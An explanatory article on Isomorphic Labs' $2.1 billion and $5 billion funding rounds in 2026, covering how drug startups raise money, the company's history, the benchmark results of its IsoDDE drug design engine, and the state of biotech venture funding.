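# Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion and $5 billion funding rounds of 2026

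## Isomorphic Labs before 2026 and how drug startups raise money

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence (AI). Alphabet, the parent company of Google, set it up in 2021. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. Jensen (2026) called the two rounds the year's largest cash infusions in biotech in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, published by the trade publication BioPharma Dive on 17 November, the day the second round was announced. Jensen noted that the second round came while the wider AI industry was stumbling and investors were selling technology shares. Isomorphic had not yet tested a drug in people.

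### How drug startups raise money

A drug company spends money for years before it sells anything. Getting a drug from the laboratory to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration takes 10 to 15 years on average and sometimes costs more than $2 billion, according to *Inside Isomorphic Labs, the secretive AI life sciences startup*, a spring 2025 CNBC profile carried by NBC Philadelphia. Clinical trials account for hundreds of millions of dollars of that, which the company loses if the drug fails in them. A startup with no sales and an unproven product can't borrow that much, so it sells shares.

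A drug startup sells shares in venture rounds. Venture capital firms collect money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and use it to buy new shares in private companies. The first round is usually called the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. In each round, a company tries to raise enough to reach a result that will persuade the next investors to pay more per share, such as a molecule that shrinks tumours in mice or a dose that people can tolerate. If it doesn't get that result, or investors have become more cautious in the meantime, it can sell shares at a lower price than before or ask its existing backers for more money in an insider round. An insider round keeps the laboratory open, but it doesn't show whether new investors would pay the same price.

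Some companies raise several rounds' worth of money at once. BioPharma Dive and the bank HSBC both call a round of $100 million or more a megaround (other counts start at $200 million). Jonathan Norris, a managing director at HSBC Innovation Banking, the bank's arm for young companies, estimated that a megaround equals "almost three traditional rounds" (BioPharma Dive, 2025). In 2024 and 2025 megarounds came to supply more than half of all venture money for biopharma. HSBC Innovation Banking attributed their growth to the rising cost of developing drugs and to companies' need for enough money to operate longer before their next result.

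Venture firms have to pay back their own investors, so they think about the exit from the start. One exit is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The round just before an IPO often draws crossover investors, funds that buy into both private and listed companies. Another exit is a sale to a bigger drugmaker, which can buy part of a company instead of all of it. Numab Therapeutics moved a single experimental antibody into a new company and sold that company to Johnson & Johnson for $1.25 billion in 2024 (BioSpace, *The Top Five Biopharma Venture Capital Raises of H1, 2025*, 2025).

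A startup can also earn money and stay independent by partnering with a larger company. The larger company pays an upfront fee for help in finding drugs and promises much bigger milestone payments if the work reaches later goals. Isomorphic's January 2024 deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis brought in $82.5 million upfront, out of a possible total of nearly $3 billion. People in the industry half-jokingly call such possible totals "biobucks" because most of the money may never arrive.

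### Trial phases and platform companies

Everything before the first test in humans is preclinical. Researchers pick a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease, look for a molecule that acts on it, and try that molecule in cells and animals. Clinical trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety. A small group of people takes the drug while doctors watch how it behaves in the body and how much of it they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests whether the drug has an effect in patients who have the disease. Phase 3 tests that effect in large groups, and regulators decide on approval mostly from its results. Most drugs that enter Phase 1 are never approved. A molecule can bind its target well and still do nothing for the patient, because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought.

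AI drug design most directly affects the early part of this sequence. Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's founder and chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that he hoped to cut the discovery stage, which comes before preclinical testing, from an average of five years to two. Sifted repeated the figure in *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). Saving three years would be a large reduction in a process that takes 10 to 15, but the trials would still take as long as patients take to respond. AI design could also help in trials if better molecules fail less often, but only trials can show whether they do.

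When a startup already has a drug, investors can at least look at the drug's results so far. By BioSpace's count, Verdiva Bio raised the second largest biopharma round of the first half of 2025, $411 million for a set of obesity drugs it had licensed from a Chinese company. Even Pathos AI, which raised the third largest at $365 million, had a leading drug that came from Novo Nordisk and was already in an early trial for prostate cancer.

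A platform company asks investors to value a method that could yield many drugs. One failure need not ruin the company, since the same method can supply the next candidate, and a method that beats ordinary drug discovery would be worth far more than any one product. It is hard to tell early on whether a method is that good, because evidence from patients arrives long after benchmarks and animal results. Isomorphic published neither a list of drugs in development nor a lead candidate, though big biotech rounds usually come with at least one of these, as MedCity News observed in *This TechBio Startup Just Raised $2B Without Disclosing a Single Detail* (2026).

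Earlier AI platforms had given investors some reason for caution. Exscientia signed partnerships with GSK and Sanofi, raised more than $600 million and went public in 2021. In 2024 it laid off a quarter of its staff, and later that year Recursion bought it for $688 million, not much more than it had raised before listing. BenevolentAI raised over $300 million and listed the same year by merging with a listed shell company. Its shares collapsed, one of its drugs failed in a trial in 2023, and it then laid off staff several times, as Sifted recounted. HSBC Innovation Banking (2025) lists another case, a preclinical platform company that went public in 2024 at a valuation of $563 million and was worth $56 million by mid-2025. A handful of failures is weak evidence of what a better method could do, and the whole sector was falling at the time. But by 2026 investors had spent two years pushing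 AI drug developers "away from platform promises and toward clinical specificity", as Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, put it to BioSpace.

### From DeepMind to a separate company

Isomorphic grew out of AlphaFold 2, an AI system from 2020 that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It was developed at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. Soon after the release, Hassabis and Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, gathered a group of employees to look for uses for the system. The group spent several months on the search, settled on drug discovery, wrote a business plan and pitched it to Alphabet. Murdoch told CNBC that Alphabet "thought it was a phenomenal idea".

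The company was registered in the UK on 24 February 2021, and the first money from Google arrived that November, though Isomorphic has never revealed the amount. In early 2022 the team had just over a dozen people in a temporary office at King's Cross. Not all of the DeepMind employees who had worked on the plan stayed with the new company, so Hassabis and Murdoch hired largely from scratch, starting with the senior executives and then adding specialists in machine learning and drug development. They said very little in public, and NBC Philadelphia describes the company's early years as "quasi-stealth mode".

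Hassabis has run both Isomorphic and DeepMind throughout. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research unit, in April 2023 and put him in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. In October 2024 it also gave him the Gemini app. That same month, he and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, as MoveTheNeedle.news noted in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The award recognised AlphaFold, and investors could reasonably take it as evidence about the people, but it does not show whether Isomorphic's molecules work as medicines. Murdoch was president of Isomorphic in 2025; by November 2026 Max Jaderberg held that post, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

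The London company formally remained an Alphabet subsidiary. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a page of data from the UK company register, lists a single shareholder and names Alphabet as the controlling party. The two registered directors are an Irish business executive and an American attorney who also holds office at DeepMind's holding company. Hassabis is not a director. The immediate parent is a US entity that Alphabet owns, so outside investors may well hold their shares there or in another company above the London one.

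Isomorphic Labs lost £2.4 million in 2021, according to the Spanish government's startup database, startups.one.gob.es. Its UK accounts, as reported by Sifted, show losses of £17 million in 2022 and £60 million in 2023. Between those two years, research and development spending rose from £12 million to £49 million and headcount from 43 to 71. The company reported no turnover in 2023. In August 2024 Alphabet invested another £182 million by buying new shares, about three times Isomorphic's 2023 loss.

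Net assets rose by £110 million in 2024, to £123 million. If the £182 million was the only new capital, the company must have used up about £70 million, which would make its 2024 loss only slightly larger than its 2023 loss. This estimate is rough because other items can also change net assets. Headcount reached 125 in the 2024 accounts, while CNBC counted more than 200 staff in spring 2025. Some of the difference could be hiring in the months between, and the accounts may also leave out staff employed by offices abroad.

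### The first outside round

Alphabet was Isomorphic Labs' only investor until March 2025. On 31 March, the company announced that it had raised $600 million in its first external round (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). Thrive Capital, a technology investor, led the round, and Alphabet and its venture arm, GV, also took part. Thrive had earlier invested in OpenAI, one of Google's main rivals in AI (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer*, 2025).

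Isomorphic planned to spend the money on computing power and AI research, on its own programmes in cancer and immunology, and on a move into biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies that patients usually take by injection. Until then it had worked mainly on small molecules of the kind used in pills. Vince Hankes, a partner at Thrive, told CNBC that building such a company was expensive because it had to pay for computing, talent, data and the drugs themselves. He also said that Isomorphic's AI researchers could have worked at any AI laboratory, which suggests that their salaries were high. Even so, the $600 million, about £460 million at the time, was enough to cover more than six years of losses at the approximate 2024 rate. Isomorphic went back to investors little more than thirteen months later, so it must have either planned to spend much faster or seen a chance to raise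 money on good terms.

The company did not disclose its valuation in the round. BioSpace put it at nearly $1.8 billion. A matching entry in HSBC's mid-2025 tables, which draw on PitchBook, lists a $579 million Series A for a preclinical platform company at $1.8 billion post-money, which includes the new cash. On those figures, the company would have been worth about $1.2 billion before the round (pre-money), and the investors together would have bought roughly a third of it. Thrive's share must have been smaller, because Alphabet and GV also invested.

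The same tables show that investors paid a high price for Isomorphic. The next-highest valuation among the AI and computational biology companies that HSBC tracked was $1.6 billion, for a Series D company with a cancer drug in Phase 2. A startup with a heart drug in Phase 2 raised $300 million at a $646 million valuation. Investors in March 2025 thus valued Isomorphic's method and people more highly than others valued companies whose drugs were already being tested in patients.

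### The slump after 2021

They did so in a bad market. Money had poured into biotech during the pandemic, a period of "frothiness" that HSBC Innovation Banking's *2025 mid-year venture healthcare report* (2025) dates from 2020 to mid-2022. Venture investment in US life sciences peaked at $49.1 billion over 2,356 deals in 2021, according to PitchBook (2025). By 2023 it had fallen to $27.4 billion over 1,733 deals. With few IPOs to provide an exit and little agreement on what companies were worth, many startups relied on funding rounds from their existing investors.

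The total recovered in 2024, to $32.4 billion, but the number of deals fell again. The recovery reached only some companies, a pattern clearest among startups raising venture money for the first time. First financings in biopharma doubled from $3.8 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024 while the number of deals dropped from 156 to 137, as BioSpace reported in *The Megaround Ruled Biopharma in 2024 as First-Time VC Funding Doubled* (2025). Seven rounds of more than $300 million accounted for most of the increase. The largest was $1 billion for Xaira Therapeutics, another AI drug company. Investors were therefore already willing to put very large sums into AI when Isomorphic sought funding. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, an Isomorphic customer, had told BioPharma Dive in an earlier interview that "We're in the AI peak at the moment."

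Venture funding for biotech then fell again. HSBC counted $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, down from $7 billion in the first and level with the worst quarter of the previous three years. First financings fell from $2.6 billion to $900 million, and the number of megarounds fell from 21 to 16. Norris blamed worries over tariffs on medicines, cuts to research funding and changes of leadership at US public health agencies. Crossover investors also withdrew, understandably, since shares in the median company that went public in 2024 had fallen 70% by the end of June 2025. Sales of startups to larger drugmakers held up better. Buyers took over 17 private drug startups in 2024, the most since 2020, and were on a similar pace in 2025.

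Isomorphic's own round accounts for part of that fall. HSBC classed the $579 million deal, which closed on or near the last day of the first quarter, as a first financing. Without it, first financings in that quarter would have totaled about $2 billion, and the drop to $900 million would still have been more than half. PitchBook figures cited by BioSpace show a milder change, with biopharma venture funding holding at around $8 billion to $9 billion a quarter for five quarters and dipping only slightly in the second quarter of 2025. The databases differ in what they include in the total, but they all show investors making fewer and larger investments. BioCentury's *Isomorphic's $600M funding among four megarounds* (2025) reports that four biotechs raised at least $100 million each in the week of Isomorphic's announcement, and that Isomorphic took most of the combined total of just over $1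 billion. No biopharma startup raised a bigger round in the first half of 2025.

Fundraising conditions improved towards the end of 2025. HSBC's *Healthcare venture markets regain momentum as capital returns* (2026) reports that venture investment in healthcare, which includes medical devices and diagnostics as well as drugs, rose from $45.4 billion in 2024 to $60 billion in 2025, and that the fourth quarter was the strongest in three years. Isomorphic had aimed to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, according to Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $600m from Thrive Capital* (2025), but it had not started a trial by then.

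## The drug design engine announced in February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), the set of AI models that its scientists use to design molecules, and published test results for part of it. This was outsiders' first detailed look at the company's software. The results were the main public technical evidence for its method, though investors in the May and November rounds may have seen more in private.

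### From AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids alone. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. AlphaFold 2 combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures to estimate how the amino acids sit relative to one another, then turns the estimates into a three-dimensional model.

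A drug designer also wants to see the protein with a drug in it. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules fit together. It uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. During training, random noise shifts the atoms of known structures out of place, and the model learns to move them back. To predict a new structure, it starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them in small steps. Different random starting points, or seeds, can lead to different predictions, so AlphaFold 3 also estimates how likely each one is to be right.

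Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledged in the IsoDDE announcement that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on structures unlike those in its training data. This is a serious weakness for drug discovery because many of the most attractive targets are proteins that nobody has managed to drug, and there may be no known structure of a molecule bound to a similar protein.

IsoDDE also predicts structures, and it adds tools for the steps before and after that prediction. LabCritics' *Isomorphic Lab's New Drug Design Engine Promises to Outdo AlphaFold 3* lists four things that drug designers need to know: the structure, how a molecule binds to it, how tightly it binds, and where else on the protein a molecule could bind. To find these other binding sites, IsoDDE looks for pockets, the hollows in a protein's surface where a small molecule can lodge. Some pockets are cryptic, meaning they open only when a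 molecule pushes its way in, so a picture of the empty protein doesn't show them. IsoDDE also models antibodies, which bind their targets with flexible loops.

A team could start a new project with only the target's sequence. The pocket finder marks places where a molecule might bind. A chemist or another AI model proposes a molecule, the structure model places it in the pocket, and the affinity model estimates how tightly it binds. The team then changes the molecule and runs the predictions again. Making and testing a molecule in a laboratory often takes weeks, so a reliable prediction saves time even if chemists still make the best few candidates.

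### Why a good fit is not yet a drug

A molecule can sit neatly in a pocket and still fall out too easily to do any good. Chemists measure binding affinity with the dissociation constant, Kd, the concentration of free drug at which half of the target molecules have drug bound to them. A lower Kd means tighter binding. It is related to the energy of binding by a simple formula:

ΔG = RT ln Kd

Here ΔG is the change in free energy when the drug binds, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and Kd is in moles per litre. At room temperature, RT is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). For a drug with a Kd of 10 nanomolar, or 10⁻⁸ moles per litre, the formula gives about −10.9 kcal/mol. For a Kd of 1 nanomolar, it gives about −12.3 kcal/mol. Binding ten times as tightly therefore lowers ΔG by only about 1.4 kcal/mol.

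Because of the logarithm, small errors in energy become large errors in affinity. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted Kd by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4, so the 10-nanomolar drug could look like a 2-nanomolar drug or a 54-nanomolar one. Late in a project, chemists are often trying to make binding two or three times tighter. A threefold improvement amounts to 0.65 kcal/mol, which an error of 1 kcal/mol can easily hide.

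Selectivity is harder still to predict, because a model must get a drug's affinities right for both its target and similar proteins. Humans have more than 500 kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many cancer targets, and most of them have similar pockets. Suppose a drug should bind one kinase at 1 nanomolar and its closest relative no more tightly than 100 nanomolar, a gap of at least 2.7 kcal/mol. If each predicted affinity has an independent error of about 1 kcal/mol, the ratio between them will typically be off by a factor of about 11.

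The molecule also has to dissolve, get through the gut wall and into cells, and survive the liver long enough to work. It must not do damage elsewhere, for example by blocking an ion channel that keeps the heartbeat regular. These requirements can conflict with one another and with binding. Adding a greasy chemical group often tightens binding but makes the molecule less soluble. Isomorphic called its February results a preview of a subset of IsoDDE's abilities. The results it chose to show covered structures, pockets and affinity, and don't establish how well the engine predicts absorption or toxicity.

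### The benchmark results

The trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International reported the main scores in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* (2026). The scores come from the company's technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026).

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and small molecule, Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | Correct predictions | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
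| Protein and small molecule, FoldBench | Correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Antibody and target, FoldBench | Correct predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| Antibody and target, 334 new complexes | DockQ above 0.8 | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Most variable antibody loop | Within 2 ångströms | 70% | AlphaFold 3: 58%; Boltz-2: 43% |
| Affinity, FEP+ 4 | Correlation | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
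| Affinity, OpenFE | Correlation | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Affinity, CASP16 | Correlation | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Pockets | Area under precision-recall curve | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Cryptic pockets | Area under precision-recall curve | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The headline claim that IsoDDE "more than doubles" the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 comes from the first row. Škrinjar and colleagues built the benchmark used there, Runs N' Poses, in 2025 to test whether models can handle pockets and molecules unlike those in their training data. It groups cases by similarity to known structures, and the first row covers the least similar group, 0 to 20%. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct when the molecule's atoms lie within about 2 ångströms of their measured positions on average, a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

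On FoldBench, a separate test set, IsoDDE's lead with small molecules is much smaller, at 11 percentage points. So the doubling applies only to the hardest cases, which are the ones where AlphaFold 3 most needed to improve. In one of them, a small molecule wedges itself into a cryptic pocket between two copies of NKG2D, a protein found on immune cells, and IsoDDE correctly predicts the structure that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. Still, IsoDDE fails on half of the cases in this group, and a chemist working on an unfamiliar target has only the model's own confidence estimate to judge in advance whether it will fail on a new molecule.

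For antibodies, the report uses DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a predicted contact between two proteins matches the real one. IsoDDE scores 76% on FoldBench but 39% on the test of 334 new complexes, because FoldBench accepts a DockQ of at least 0.23 while the other test counts only scores above 0.8. With 1,000 seeds, or separate attempts, per complex, 59% of its predictions scored above 0.8, and it placed the most variable loop correctly 84% of the time. A company with plenty of computing power can run that many attempts for a few promising antibodies, but doing so for each of a million candidates would be much harder.

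The affinity results are compared with a stronger method, free energy perturbation (FEP), which uses physics to calculate the difference in binding energy between two similar molecules, A and B. A computer simulates the motion of the atoms while gradually turning A into B, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water. Subtracting the energy change in water from the energy change in the pocket gives the difference in binding energy. The method is slow and needs a good experimental structure of the protein to start from. FEP+, a commercial version from the software company Schrödinger, is a common standard for accuracy.

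IsoDDE clearly beat FEP+ on one set and nearly tied it on the other, leading by 0.01. Even a tie would be useful, because IsoDDE needs no experimental structure and is much faster. Its accuracy also held up across molecules with low, medium and high similarity to its training data, according to the Clinical Laboratory International article. These results use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise linearly with the measured values. It shows how well a model ranks molecules, but a model could overestimate every affinity by 2 kcal/mol and still score 1, so the correlations don't measure the size of the errors in Kd.

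The third affinity set comes from CASP16, the 2024 round of a contest in which research groups predict results that the organisers haven't yet published. Isomorphic reported its score in 2026, after the answers were published. Even if IsoDDE wasn't trained on any of those answers, its developers didn't have to commit to predictions before seeing them, as the contestants did.

The pocket results are the most uneven. A model scores 1 if it ranks every amino acid that lines a pocket above all the others, while a random ranking scores roughly the share of amino acids that line one, which is usually small. IsoDDE is well ahead of P2Rank, a widely used open program, on pockets in general. On cryptic pockets it scores 0.17, which is better than P2Rank but far from reliable. Isomorphic Labs wrote that its pocket finder approaches the performance of fragment soaking, an experiment in which researchers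 soak protein crystals in tiny molecules to see where the molecules stick, but the low score makes that hard to believe for cryptic pockets.

The company's best example is a cryptic, or hidden, pocket on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. For 15 years researchers thought the main place to drug cereblon was the pocket where thalidomide binds. Dippon and colleagues found a second, hidden pocket by experiment and published it in 2026. IsoDDE located both from cereblon's sequence alone. When given the molecules that bind there, it placed them within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of their measured positions, a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond. Jaderberg told Endpoints News, in an interview that Patsnap Synapse reposted, that such abilities "literally unlock new targets". But cereblon is a single case that Isomorphic picked after the second pocket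 had been found, so the average score over many cryptic pockets is a better guide to how IsoDDE would perform on another protein.

### What Isomorphic released and what it withheld

Anyone may copy and reuse the 27-page technical report, but Isomorphic did not release the model, its code or any online service for running it. The report gives few details about how the model works or how the company trained it. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 at length in journal articles and given other researchers access to them. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, told Nature. Nature's report appears in Scientific American as *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* (2026).

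AlQuraishi still called IsoDDE a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, and thought its results with unfamiliar molecules meant Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel". His opinion carries some weight because he has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. Jaderberg would say only that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the improvement came from computing power, data and algorithms together.

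Researchers disagreed about how much of IsoDDE's performance came from data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had long sought access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much those structures had helped. Drugmakers have solved many structures of their own molecules bound to targets and never published them. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, said the company used public data, synthetic data and sources that it would try to license. Jaderberg added that Isomorphic had built other versions of IsoDDE with different data, including some for its partners. In November 2026 the American drugmaker MSD agreed to combine its own data with IsoDDE for cancer research, as Robinson (2026) reported in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*.

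Private data would also affect how to interpret the benchmark. Isomorphic says the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses are highly dissimilar to IsoDDE's training set. If that set includes unpublished structures, outsiders would need a list of them to check that claim, since a test case unlike any public structure might closely resemble one in a drugmaker's archive. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was getting large gains from public data. If he is right, the result is more impressive as science and easier for a rival to match.

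AI4Science's *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a blog post by a researcher who declares an interest in an open chemistry model, notes that Isomorphic published no DNA or RNA results for IsoDDE. The omission is puzzling because AlphaFold 3 handles both as well as proteins, and its developers argued that learning about all of them together improved the model. Isomorphic may have found that it could do better by specialising, or it may still have been tuning that part of the model. The missing results matter little for most of the drugs Isomorphic has talked about, which act on proteins. The post's more serious complaint is that other researchers can't run IsoDDE on test cases of their own choosing because they don't have access to it.

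### Open rivals

Boltz-2 is the natural comparison because anyone can run it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released it in 2025, and like IsoDDE it predicts binding affinity as well as structure. According to Nature's report, open models modeled on AlphaFold 3 had come close to matching AlphaFold 3 by the time IsoDDE appeared. But Boltz-2 still trailed on antibodies, producing a high-quality prediction for only 2% of Isomorphic's 334 antibody complexes, compared with 17% for AlphaFold 3. The gap was much smaller on the most variable loop alone, where Boltz-2 scored 43% and AlphaFold 3 scored 58%. Boltz-2 often got the loop roughly right but attached the antibody to its target incorrectly.

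Corso, who now leads the company Boltz, called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". The day after Isomorphic's announcement, Deep Origin (2026), an American company that sells drug design software, put out a press release congratulating Isomorphic on catching up. Its founder, Michael Antonov, had presented results for its program DODock at a conference in Copenhagen in August 2025, and Deep Origin said that these already reached IsoDDE's level on Runs N' Poses. The claim covers only one of IsoDDE's tasks and does not cover antibodies, but it suggests that Isomorphic's lead in placing small molecules was narrower than a comparison with a model from 2024 implied.

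A large test of open models on new structures better shows what this kind of software can do for a chemist. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, published in eLife, covers 557 molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers solved all the structures after the models' training cut-off dates. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1, another open model, each placed more than half of the molecules within 2 ångströms. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the models outperformed DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program, both at placing known binders and at predicting their potency.

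The same models did worse in virtual screens, in which a computer searches a large library for the few molecules that bind. They had trouble rejecting false positives, molecules that score well in the screen but fail in the laboratory. Their mistakes differed from those of the docking program, so a chemist might do best to use both. The study did not include IsoDDE, which may well be better at this. But the FEP+ and OpenFE sets consist of molecules whose affinity had already been measured, mostly close variants of one another. A model can rank those well and still give high scores to molecules that don't bind at all, which are far more numerous.

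By October 2026 some critics thought the whole field had reached a limit. Saram Consulting's *The Generalization Wall* (2026) argues that Runs N' Poses and three other benchmarks show the same problem: the models interpolate between examples they have seen and fail outside them. Saram sells AI software for the drug industry, so it isn't hostile to the technology. Its argument fits the open models well. AlphaFold 3, for example, succeeded on only 23% of the least familiar cases. The argument fits IsoDDE less well, because IsoDDE succeeded on half of those cases, and a model that could only interpolate should not do that if Isomorphic's account of the training data is right.

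### From scores to new molecules

Predicting how a given molecule binds is easier than inventing a good one. In September 2026, Jaderberg argued in *Building a new path to make medicines with AI* that IsoDDE can invent good molecules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 enthusiastically covered his review of the company's first five years in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026). Drug companies usually begin by testing a fixed library of 100,000 to a billion compounds, which takes months or years, and then spend years more improving the best ones. IsoDDE searches the whole space of possible small-molecule drugs, which may number 10⁶⁰, by generating batches of new molecules and improving them over many rounds. It produces designs in days. Laboratory tests had confirmed that the molecules had good drug-like properties, and some of them worked through new mechanisms or in previously unknown pockets.

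A computer that had scored a trillion molecules every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10³⁰ of the 10⁶⁰ possible molecules. IsoDDE searches only part of this space, moving from one promising molecule to a better one, much as a game-playing program explores a few good lines and ignores most legal moves. Jaderberg drew this parallel in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to 'Solve All Diseases' with AI*. He had worked on game-playing programs at DeepMind, including AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. Isomorphic Labs said in November 2026 that it also had AI agents that reason about biological systems and work together with the prediction models.

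Prediction errors matter more in a search of this kind than in a benchmark. If 1,000 molecules all have a true Kd of 10 nanomolar, and a model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol, the molecule that looks best will on average appear to bind about 3.2 kcal/mol more strongly than it does. Its predicted Kd will be about 0.04 nanomolar, more than 200 times too low. The harder a program searches, the more likely it is to find molecules whose binding the model overestimates, and a good average score on a fixed set of test molecules does little to prevent this.

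The AI4Science post called laboratory validation, which means making the molecules and measuring them, the ultimate test of IsoDDE, and noted in February that Isomorphic had not yet discussed any. The laboratory results in Jaderberg's review partly fill that gap. One chart compares IsoDDE's optimisation of a molecule with the work of human experts. If the comparison was fair, it is closer to what investors were paying for than any score on Runs N' Poses. But the chart identifies the protein only as "Target D", so outside chemists can't judge how hard the problem was or repeat the measurements.

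## The $2.1 billion round of May 2026 and biotech's uneven recovery

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $2.1 billion Series B on 12 May, three months after announcing IsoDDE. Only one biotech had ever raised a larger round. The Series B was three and a half times the size of Isomorphic's first outside round, and Thrive Capital led both. Alphabet and GV also returned, while MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore, the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund and CapitalG invested for the first time.

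CapitalG was a new investor, but it is Alphabet's fund for larger private companies, so three of the seven named investors were part of Isomorphic's parent. A fourth, Thrive, already owned shares. The only newcomers from outside Alphabet were state-backed funds, whose arrival Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) also noted. A newcomer that leads a round has no earlier stake to protect, so it has good reason to bargain. An existing shareholder has mixed motives, because a high price makes its new shares more expensive but its old ones look more valuable. Isomorphic did not say how much each investor put in, so the round is only partial evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

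The company also did not disclose its valuation. Biswas of Reuters reported that it did not immediately respond when the agency asked. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate what share of Isomorphic the investors bought. An investment of $2.1 billion would buy 21% of a company worth $10 billion after the round, but 10.5% of one worth $20 billion.

The British government's stake was probably tiny. Its fund had started only the month before. In *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company redefining how medicines are designed*, the UK Government (2026) put the fund's typical investment at £1 million to £10 million but declined to give amounts for individual companies. Even £10 million would be about 0.6% of the £1.6 billion round. The fund allows exceptions, but unless it made a very large one for Isomorphic, the government's investment was more an endorsement than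 a significant source of money.

Isomorphic planned to spend the money on developing and running IsoDDE, moving its own drug programmes towards trials, and hiring AI researchers, engineers, drug designers and clinical staff for its offices in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Fortune (2026), which interviewed Hassabis after the round, reported that the money would also go towards generating more data, which could matter a good deal if the sceptics are right that private data explains much of IsoDDE's performance. The company gave no budget for these plans. At roughly the rate of its 2024 losses, £1.6 billion would have lasted more than 20 years, so the investors were clearly paying for a much larger operation.

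Hassabis said Isomorphic had now shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound". In May, the public evidence for this was mainly the February benchmark scores and the company's partnerships with large drugmakers. Jaderberg's account of the laboratory results came out four months later.

Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round in May 2026 was then the second-largest biotech venture round, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022 to study how cells might be rejuvenated, according to BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026). Isomorphic's $5 billion round in November surpassed both.

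### How much of the recovery was Isomorphic

Biotech was coming out of a poor year for funding. S&P Global (2026) counted 237 venture rounds for US biotechs in 2025, a quarter fewer than in 2024. The rounds raised $13.3 billion in total, and both figures were the lowest since at least 2021. HSBC's total for 2025 is higher, but it also includes medical devices and diagnostics.

The first half of 2026 looked much better. BioPharma Dive (2026) reports that at least 68 companies raised more than $9.1 billion in total between January and June, the most in any first half since its records began in 2022. Rounds of $100 million or more supplied 76% of the money, and 42 rounds went to companies already testing a drug in people. Isomorphic alone accounts for 23% of the total, but without it, rounds of $100 million or more would still supply about 69% of the rest.

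BioCentury counted about twice as much money in *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026), which covers 366 rounds with disclosed amounts. Fourteen megarounds, which BioCentury defines as rounds of $200 million or more, raised $6.1 billion, nearly a third of the total. That implies a total of a little over $18 billion. Isomorphic's round was about 11% of that total and just over a third of the megaround money.

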